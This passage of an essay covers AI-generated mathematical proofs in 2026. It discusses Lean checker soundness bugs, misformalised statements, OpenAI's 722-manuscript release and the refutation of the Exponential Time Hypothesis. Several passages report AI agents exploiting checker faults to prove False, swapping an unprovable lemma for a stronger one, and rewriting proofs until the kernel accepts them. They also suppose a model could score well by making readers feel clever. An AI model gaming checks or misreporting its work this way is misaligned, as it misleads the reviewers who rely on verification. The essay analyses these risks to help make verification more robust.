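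Resolution is betting that AI can help with that step too. Its researchers hope to prove that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour rare if training continues for long enough, under assumptions that real training may not fully meet. They expect proofs to help them filter out bad ideas and so automate more of their research. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* repeats Resolution's claim that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory. Resolution also has a team that intends to build on MIRI's research, including tiling agents, so it may find out whether Bob's estimate of a week or a month still holds. But Bob could still be right about Alice's box even if Resolution succeeds, because its plan has people and AI models working together on definitions, arguments and experiments, which requires a much wider channel than the box allows.

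### Useful by whose standard?

Bob's verdict depends on his belief that only a pivotal act counts as useful. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that many people and institutions could make the world safer through separate actions, and that this might be more practicable and less risky than a single act by one group. On that view, contributing to a shared effort is a good way to help. Bob grants that the box would have put some branches of mathematics decades ahead.

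azsantosk (2022), in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, tries to get from ordinary usefulness to a pivotal act by way of money. The plan is to use a mathematical AI to earn $100 billion or more in areas such as finance and materials science, then pay for an international organisation that finds dangerous AI research and persuades people to stop it. By the post's figures, the CIA costs about $15 billion a year, so the money would last for several years. A commenter objected that this was really two plans, one for making a fortune and one for saving the world with it, and that plenty of clever people were already working on the first. azsantosk agreed, and also agreed that a very rich backer could start on the second immediately. The AI is therefore not essential to the plan.

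None of these arguments shows that a confined prover would lack ordinary economic or scientific value. Bob's field has unusually few theorems waiting for a proof, and cryptography, which covers the first item on the list of twenty uses, is in nearly the opposite position. Cryptographers have precise definitions of what it means for a code to be secure, but they lack a proof that any practical code with a short key meets them against every efficient attack. Such a proof would be extremely hard to find, because it would also show that P ≠ NP, another of the Millennium problems. But a bank could use the code without understanding the proof.

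## Whether a checked proof proves the intended statement

A bank could use a provably unbreakable code without understanding the proof, but it would need to be sure that the theorem means the code is secure. Lean can accept a theorem that isn't true in the sense its author intended if the checking software has a bug, the proof relies on an unproved assumption, or the formal statement doesn't match what the author meant. Software can find most bugs and unproved assumptions, but it is much worse at detecting that a statement has the wrong meaning.

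### Faults in the checker

In Lean, the statement False should have no proof. Anyone who could prove it could prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Kernel faults that make False provable are called soundness bugs, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, describes them as rare.

Lean's developers fixed two bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), this bug did not give attackers any new ability, because a hostile file could exploit it only by running its own program in the same process as the kernel, and a program with that much access can already fool Lean in cruder ways. Comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, was safe.

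Ramana Kumar found the other bug, which Lean (2026) fixed six days later, and this one did work against Comparator. Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, didn't have the same bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. In a post-mortem that *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes, de Moura reports that a supposed proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, also got past a week-old copy of nanoda.

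De Moura adds that ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the official kernel's fault, because another part of Lean catches the bad term first. An honest mathematician would never have run into it. That is less reassuring when the author is an AI that was rewarded for getting proofs accepted. AI is also getting good at finding such faults. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness faults, which OpenAI had found by having AI attack Lean, and that an agent turned one of them into two proofs of False. Outside the kernel, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in how Lean handles text, since fixed by Lean's developers, that made a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem look correct.

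The best defence is to run several checkers, since the same file would then have to pass all of them for a false proof to be accepted. Comparator can run nanoda as well as the official kernel, so the user needs only one of them to be correct. Kumar's file shows that two may not be enough against someone looking for faults in both. The checkers also have to differ from each other. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, derives directly from the official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two probably share some bugs.

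Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Such proofs still have to assume that some logic is consistent, because by Gödel's theorem a consistent logic with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But *Safety Is Π₁* points out that for many theorems, consistency is the only assumption needed. Suppose Lean proved a false theorem that every whole number passes some test a computer can run. Some number would fail the test, and Lean could prove this by running the test on that number, which would contradict the theorem. So if Lean's logic is consistent, any theorem of this kind that it proves is true. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind.

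### Assumptions that nobody has proved

Lean's list of axioms reveals any "sorry", but judging the rest of the list takes more care, because honest authors add axioms too.

The proof in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) depends on the three standard axioms and 1,215 others. Each of the others records the result of a calculation that a compiled program did instead of the kernel, so the reader also has to trust Lean's compiler. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), which concerns finite number systems, assumes two published results as axioms and runs 25 checking programs outside the kernel. It includes these in a list of everything the reader has to trust. Independent checkers such as Lean4Lean can't repeat the 25 calculations, so they help less here.

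*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's ordinary coding assistant, solved all 100 tasks in a set of software proofs by the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 of the proofs relied on nothing beyond the three standard axioms. The model hadn't necessarily cheated on the other 11, because lemmas already in the projects could contain gaps or compiled calculations, and a proof inherits the assumptions of any lemma it uses. With Lwin's system, which has a second AI review each proof, the same model again solved all 100 tasks, and 96 of the proofs relied only on the standard axioms.

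The axiom list also can't reveal an assumption that is part of the theorem. The main theorem in the Kakeya project of Asher and colleagues had this form:

```
StickyFrostmanHypothesis → KakeyaSetConjecture 3
```

This theorem establishes the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions if a certain estimate holds. The project declared no axioms of its own, so its axiom list would look clean whether or not anyone had proved the estimate. The separate team from Nankai University and ByteDance did prove it. The condition is in the theorem's statement, but a reader who looked only at the axioms would have mistaken the theorem for an unconditional one.

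### Statements that say something else

Everybody knows that n − 1 is less than n. Here are three ways to write it in Lean.

```
theorem a (n : Nat) : n - 1 < n
theorem b (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : n - 1 < n
theorem c (n : Int) : n - 1 < n
```

Statement a is false. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, and at n = 0 the statement becomes 0 < 0. Statement b excludes 0, and statement c uses the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1, so both are true. The same convention can turn a false claim into a true one. In ordinary arithmetic, n − 1 ≥ 0 fails at n = 0, but in Lean it holds for every natural number. A prover would prove it immediately, and Lean's verdict would not show that anything was wrong.

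A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its conditions. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody knows whether an odd number can be perfect, but Euler proved that any such number must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Suppose somebody formalizes the conjecture that no odd perfect number exists, adds Euler's result as a condition, and types 2 instead of 1. No odd number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the formal statement is true whether or not the conjecture is.

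```
theorem no_odd_perfect (n : Nat) (h1 : n % 2 = 1)
    (h2 : n % 4 = 2) (h3 : Nat.Perfect n) : False := by
  lia
```

Here n % 4 is the remainder when n is divided by 4. No n satisfies both h1 and h2, because an odd number never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. One line of routine arithmetic therefore proves the theorem without using h3, even though the theorem appears to rule out odd perfect numbers. The list of axioms used in the proof would not reveal the problem.

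People can guard against this by asking for an example that meets all the conditions. If the typist had written 1, the number 5 would satisfy h1 and h2. But an example that also satisfied h3 would be an odd perfect number, so here the full test is as hard as the original problem.

Lean also supplies values where ordinary mathematics has none. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives essentially this example. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0, so r doesn't exist either. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so in Lean n = 0 and r = 1, and the kernel accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

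Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether a definition like this one refers to anything, and conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. That is true in the worst case, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. A careful translator could also require a proof that n exists before using it.

A prover can also change a statement's meaning without changing its text. The greatest member of a set belongs to the set, and no other member is larger. Lwin points out that a file could redefine "greatest" so that any member of the set qualifies. Lean would then accept a proof that 3 is the greatest of the numbers from 1 to 10.

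According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* prevents this by comparing the theorem and every definition its statement uses with the versions in the user's trusted file, and by allowing only axioms on a permitted list. The user must not have built the suspect file before running Comparator, because building it could have altered the trusted file. A participant in a Lean community discussion of claimed proofs suggests that trusted files import only Mathlib, so that everyone has a clear target.

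The protection weakens when the solver has to supply part of the statement. Suppose a contest asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having solvers complete the statement "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if ___". The organisers want "True" or "False". A solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank, prove that it is equivalent to itself, and pass every automatic check. Lean's developers therefore insist that every answer of this kind get a further check, possibly by a person.

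### How often statements are wrong

Experts make these mistakes too. For *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked people with Lean experience to re-examine two benchmarks that other experts had written. They repaired about 15 errors in miniF2F, which has 244 problems in its test set, and about 20 in FIMO, which has 149 problems. One faulty statement came from a 1962 Olympiad problem that asked for all x satisfying an inequality. The formal version required a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, but not that everything in the range is a solution. Under the same kind of statement, proving that x lies between 0 and 1 would count as solving x² = x, even though the only solutions are 0 and 1.

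Error rates for machine-translated statements are harder to measure, because someone has to compare each statement with its source. A language model translated the 57,000 statements in Lean Workbook, and another model judged the translations. Liu and colleagues think this kind of check can't guarantee that the meanings match, and note that people mostly use these collections for training, where errors do less harm.

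In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. In an algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the parts the AI had proved seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib. These were critics' quick judgements on 2 of the 26 books, so they don't give an overall error rate. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly by using other AIs, and those checks missed errors that readers found quickly.

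In the Kakeya project, people caught four wrong statements. One appeared when an agent couldn't prove a lemma and replaced it with a stronger, unprovable one. Another had conditions that nothing could satisfy, like the theorem about odd perfect numbers. Asher and colleagues then told their reviewing agents to look first for counterexamples and impossible conditions. They still treat faithfulness as something only human or AI reviewers can assess.

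A small error rate among statements can become a large one among proved theorems. Suppose people give a prover 1,000 open problems, and 100 of the statements contain a slip that makes them easy. The prover solves 60 of those and 3% of the 900 correct ones, which is 27. Then 60 of its 87 successes, or 69%, are proofs of faulty statements, although only 10% of the statements were faulty. I made these numbers up, and many slips make a statement harder, but the direction of the effect is general. The harder the real problems are, the more likely a surprising success comes from a faulty statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues were therefore right to have experts compare each Erdős statement with the original question after AlphaProof Nexus had solved it.

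### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

When OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, it published a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they don't match, though they don't claim that either proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem. The theorem proved in Lean may well be the intended statement, even though the paper contains arguments that no machine has checked.

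In their simplest example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for a Lean version, the model returned a valid proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as evidence for the original argument would have been misled. A system that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it doesn't have to preserve the original reasoning, and it can't if that reasoning is wrong.

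They document two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One concerns a function F of two variables and a related function G that solves an equation involving F. According to the paper, bounding the first m + 4 derivatives of F is enough to bound the first m derivatives of G. The Lean code requires bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F. The argument breaks F into waves and adds up their contributions. Solving for G multiplies the contribution of a wave with frequency k by about |k|, while each extra derivative of F divides it by the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like 1/|k|³, which is just fast enough for the total to be finite in two dimensions. With the fifth derivative required by the Lean code, they shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which is faster than necessary.

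The other mismatch is larger. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by using a theorem cited from the literature. The Lean proof splits the same term differently and uses a more elementary fact instead of that theorem, and its bound depends on an additional quantity. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are hard to compare.

Neither mismatch threatens the Lean theorem, because every later step in the Lean code uses the bounds that the code proves. But because of the mismatches, the code doesn't verify the paper's proof, which needs the same refereeing as any other. OpenAI in effect conceded this when it told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, which is a reasonable explanation. Bastounis and colleagues also expect, based on a preliminary look, to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's Euler proof.

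They used GPT-6 Astra to help find the mismatches, and it found each one in just over three minutes. They then compared the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. AI can reduce the work of such comparisons, but someone still has to check its results.

This limits how far a checker can replace trust in the prover, because people learn mathematics from papers. If an AI writes both the paper and the Lean code, a reader who believes the paper because the kernel accepted the code is still trusting the AI to have stated the same theorem in both.

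### Checking the statement but not the proof

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved half of another Millennium problem. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a precise mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part. It asked five outside physicists to assess the result, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied.

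Mint reports that the physicists checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They published that code but not the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they "do not claim to fully understand". This division of labour is sensible because the physicists couldn't have followed every line of the code, and the kernel can't check whether the formal statement captures what they mean by a theory that exists. Their part is still difficult, since existence involves many conditions, and a formal statement that left one out would be easier to prove. OpenAI also chose the committee, so the judgement would be more convincing if physicists with no connection to the company repeated it, which they can do because the code is public.

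People had less to judge in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal statement already existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Claude's proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It has to exclude 1 because the function has no value there, but Lean assigns one anyway. Their project also proved a classic theorem of Dirichlet about prime numbers in the same theory, which would probably have failed if their definitions had been badly wrong.

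Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks, and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives many of the details. All 175,187 files compiled. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4Lean accepted every file after he raised a step limit that five of them had hit. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. He also tested whether the result could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

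Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib checked an inert export of the proof, so hostile code in the original files could not run. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says two comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems match their intended statements. On 22 November the official kernel was still rechecking the full export, but several independent checkers had finished. A fault that got past all of them would be far more surprising than the one behind the Collatz file, which had to get past only two.

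Even here, a headline can overstate the theorem. Alpöge said that the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and the formal theorems cover the functions that Dirichlet introduced. The Russian report points out that they don't automatically extend to broader families of functions, though some mathematicians would also use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for the hypothesis about those families.

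### What people still have to judge

*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which uses Lean to verify a cryptographic system, points out that a theorem about multiplication tells us little if the proof assistant's definition of multiplication is wrong. A kernel cannot detect this error because it checks the proof using only the definition in the file, so a person has to compare that definition with the intended concept.

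In pure mathematics, that comparison is about meaning. Whether Mathlib's zeta function is Riemann's doesn't depend on anything that happens after the proof, and no experiment could settle it. Yang–Mills comes closest to an exception, since the idea came from physics and physicists had to do the comparing. But they weren't judging whether quarks behave as the theory predicts. If an experiment contradicted the theory tomorrow, the theorem would still be true. (A specification for software that controls a machine is another matter, because it can be wrong about the machine.)

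The people who judge whether a formal statement has the intended meaning can be tired, rushed or persuaded. An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can influence that judgment by explaining to a reviewer why the statement is faithful. How much this matters depends on who wrote the statement, when they wrote it and how many definitions it uses. People had fixed a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. For Meta's textbooks, an AI wrote 45,000 declarations, and anyone who wanted to build on all of them would have to judge them all. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a single wrong statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything that later authors build on that statement.

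Further proofs, such as Sutherland's test of equivalent statements and AlphaProof Nexus's check on the first terms of each number sequence, can reduce the risk. A wrong definition is unlikely to pass many such tests, but choosing them takes the same understanding of the idea as reading the definition.

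## How many theorems mathematics can absorb

Somebody has to check that a formal statement has the intended meaning. While proofs were hard to find, mathematicians had plenty of time to check each new theorem's statement. AI provers have now made proofs easier to find, so something else will limit how many theorems people want. The limit could be the number of problems people have stated, the time they have to read solutions, or the uses they have for the results.

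### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model that had solved Navier–Stokes. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from the prompt telling the agent to resolve the problem even if it was "open". According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

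Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Outsiders can't judge how good that is, because OpenAI hasn't published the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

In the best-known result, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any fixed limit below 1, and the Riemann hypothesis lowers it to 1/2. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis 45 days later. A number theorist who had spent those weeks working through the 199-page paper might have learned a useful method, but the theorem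 was already out of date.

The release also included 90 of the 500 problems that one website, using AI rankings, lists as the most important in mathematics. If one company can settle or advance almost a fifth of such a list in a day, people could run out of famous problems. They won't run out of problems altogether, since both people and AIs can write new statements. Some of the questions in the release were so specific that several mathematicians suggested the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI.

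### Corrections and the shortage of readers

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. According to thezvi, none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions.

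OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (about 2%) within days. The true share with errors is probably higher, because few people had read the papers closely by then. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors. The withdrawn papers illustrate a danger that Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, had described months earlier in the Indian Express article *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Inaccurate drafts are easy to produce, and their errors spread when other people build on them.

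Lean would have caught the sign error. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, but it would have saved readers only part of the work. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Readers also have to find out which results matter. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed notable to him, and one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which filled a document of about 40 pages.

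A specialist who needed a week to read each manuscript carefully would take about 14 years to read all 722, and a week is optimistic for a paper of 199 pages. At three hours per family, the successful attempts took the equivalent of about 46 days of ChatGPT Pro.

### What mathematicians asked for

Before the release, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group's nine members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, and it takes no payment.

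The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that continue, it distinguishes between papers that at least one mathematician fully understands and papers that nobody understands yet. It says a mathematician who understands a paper should publish and defend it in the usual way. The table compares the group's main requests for papers that nobody understands yet with what OpenAI did a week later.

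| Recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Deposit results in a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the cost for each result | Prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average for computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
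| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | The number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| Pay for the work of understanding the results, under the control of mathematicians | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Late in October, OpenAI tried giving chosen experts a role in releasing new results. The group advised against this too. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists its reasons as unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection.

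More than 300 mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, and about 700 others joined online. Many complained that companies had published papers that people could hardly read and had kept other results secret. According to Hindustan Times, they feared that secrecy would lead to avoidable errors and an "illusion of progress". Buzzard told the meeting that the companies were doing only one part of the job. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, feared that mathematical knowledge would end up behind paywalls and people would have to pay for a chatbot to understand research. The meeting produced no joint statement.

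Jon Keating, a vice-president of the Royal Society, was more hopeful at the London meeting. He thought AI could bring a golden age of mathematics if companies disclosed their results in full. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, had welcomed the October release as the start of a new era, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A week before the London meeting, 32 mathematicians at a Harvard summit had recommended adapting to the technology. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes curated collections of results, more credit for explaining mathematics and other work besides proving theorems, and formal proofs that supplement ordinary ones.

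### True statements or human understanding

These disagreements depend partly on whether people think mathematics produces true statements or understanding. Once Lean has checked them, 722 manuscripts are an enormous gain in true statements, but most of the work of understanding them hasn't started.

There is a good argument for counting true statements, because people can build on a result without having found it themselves. Many papers prove theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X". Once somebody proves the hypothesis, X follows immediately, even if the proof is 17 million lines of Lean that nobody ever understands. OpenAI reports that its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May had inspired further work by August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

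Tao takes the other side, arguing in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that solving problems is a means to broader ends, and that continuing to optimise it alone is "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports the lecture. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Guardian that the ideas are buried in the AI proofs she has examined. The Greek news site ot.gr repeats her remark and reports that Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney compared two results Alpöge got using AI. In July, Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, he reported huge progress on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with a special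 kind of balance, but this taught mathematicians far less because he gave no sign of how the AI had done it.

Williamson's comparison suggests that the two sides agree more than they seem to, because a proof can both show that a statement is true and explain why. They disagree about results that show a statement is true without explaining why. Even these may help people find an explanation later, since it is easier to look for a good proof when you know whether the statement is true.

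Whether a proof is understood, however, depends on who reads it. V(s, p) does not take a reader as an input, but any measure of understanding must. A proof that only a few specialists understand in 2026 may be clear to every graduate student in 2040, even if its text hasn't changed. So "prove this theorem" is output-specified, while "help mathematicians understand why it is true" is outcome-specified. An AI could do the second job by teaching well, but if its developers measured success by asking readers whether they understood, it could also score well by making them feel clever.

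Developers can ask for proofs with properties that often go with understanding. Length is the easiest of these to measure. Someone could ask a prover for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under a million lines, and the checker would only have to count the lines to enforce that limit. Alpöge expects people to simplify his proof massively. But a short proof can still be obscure, and only readers can confirm whether it is clear.

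### What the demand would cost

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for the average October result cost $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten August solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 each, which is within that range. These figures may leave out failures. If each of the 4,000 attempts used as much computing as a successful one, OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts per result, and the $1,000 upper figure becomes $11,000.

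The table below multiplies such costs by the amount of mathematics people might want. It assumes that mathematicians publish 150,000 papers a year, each with one main theorem, and have listed 100,000 open problems. Both numbers are deliberately generous guesses. For comparison, the table assumes total AI spending of $700 billion a year, close to the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

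| Demand | Cost of each | Total | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 results a year, counting only successful attempts | $1,000 | $150 million a year | 0.02% |
| 150,000 results a year, with 11 attempts per result | $11,000 | $1.65 billion a year | 0.2% |
| 100,000 listed problems, one attempt each | $1,000 | $100 million, once | 0.01% |
| 1,000 very hard problems a year | $10 million | $10 billion a year | 1.4% |

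The last row assumes somewhat more computing per problem than OpenAI seems to have spent on Navier–Stokes. Even if every guess is too low by a factor of ten, the first three rows are still about 2% or less.

Cheap proofs could create demand that doesn't exist now. If AI wrote a hundred papers for every one that mathematicians publish today, at $11,000 each, they would cost $165 billion a year, or about 24% of the total. But if there are 100,000 research mathematicians, each would have to read about three papers a week for every paper to get one reader. AI systems could do the reading instead. Four other papers in the October release already cite the one about the zeta function, and Lean lets a prover use a theorem without examining its proof. Long chains of theorems could use a great deal of computing this way, but someone would still have to want the final result.

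Limited demand for theorems makes it harder to confine very capable AI to mathematics. Mathematicians could probably have every theorem they wanted for a small share of what companies spend on AI, so the companies would still need to sell the rest of their computing for other uses.

### Theorems that hand over an algorithm

Some theorems are valuable to people with no interest in mathematics. This happens most directly when the proof is *constructive*, meaning that it shows how to build the thing the theorem claims exists. The odd-square proof is constructive because line 5 gives a formula for the required number.

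Other proofs establish that something exists without producing it. One example is the proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational (a ratio of whole numbers). It uses the number a = √2^√2. If a is rational, then √2 raised to the power √2 is such a case. If a is irrational, then a raised to the power √2 is, because the result is 2. The proof doesn't determine which of the two it is.

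When a theorem claims that a fast method exists for solving some problem, a constructive proof contains the method. Without seeing the proof, people could get the method from Alice's one-bit box only by asking many questions.

The most discussed example of 2026 concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set so that every condition on a list is satisfied. Each condition mentions at most three switches, as in "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. There are faster methods, but according to the ETH, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest lists when n is large, for some fixed number δ above 0.

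To refute this, a method must be *subexponential*, meaning that its number of steps eventually falls below 2^(δn) for every positive δ. For example, 2^√n is subexponential. With 100 switches, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while 2^√n is 1,024.

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a subexponential method for 3-SAT. OpenAI's method counts exactly how many settings of the variables satisfy the conditions, so a count of 0 means there is no solution. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper does, but it is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

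Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent examination with Ryan Williams of MIT. They warned against taking their participation as certification, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the examination as still in progress. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another refutation, posted by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which is 18 pages long, elementary and self-contained. Given two AI proofs, a Lean check and a short human proof, it would be very surprising if the hypothesis survived.

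The short proof appeared only a month after the AI proofs, which also makes it the best evidence that a result nobody understands can lead to one that people understand. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas but used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore constructions. Most researchers had believed the hypothesis, so learning that it was false may have helped as much as anything in the AI proofs. Impagliazzo would still have preferred a person to find the proof and explain how they thought of it, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

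The new methods won't speed up anyone's software yet. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every setting only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write down the conditions for a problem that large. The methods are also too slow to show that P = NP, which would require a method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI as saying that practical improvements "will require significant further research".

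The refutation may be more useful for giving researchers a reason to resume looking for faster methods for other problems. Hundreds of papers prove that if the ETH is true, no method for some other problem, in biology or databases for example, can be faster than a certain speed. Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer rule out faster methods because the ETH is false.

### From a theorem to a faster program

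OpenAI has other results that might affect ordinary computing sooner. According to thezvi, matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers, takes up most of the world's computing. The method taught in school uses n³ multiplications for two n × n grids. OpenAI claims a method that needs a number that grows like n^2.25, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the company has also claimed a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. If both claims hold, there is no reason to keep looking for a method with a lower exponent.

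A theorem about growth allows any fixed multiple, so it doesn't guarantee a saving at a particular size. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but if the real count is a million times n^2.25, the new method is much slower at this size and faster only for much larger grids. As of October, thezvi knew of no case in which it was faster in practice.

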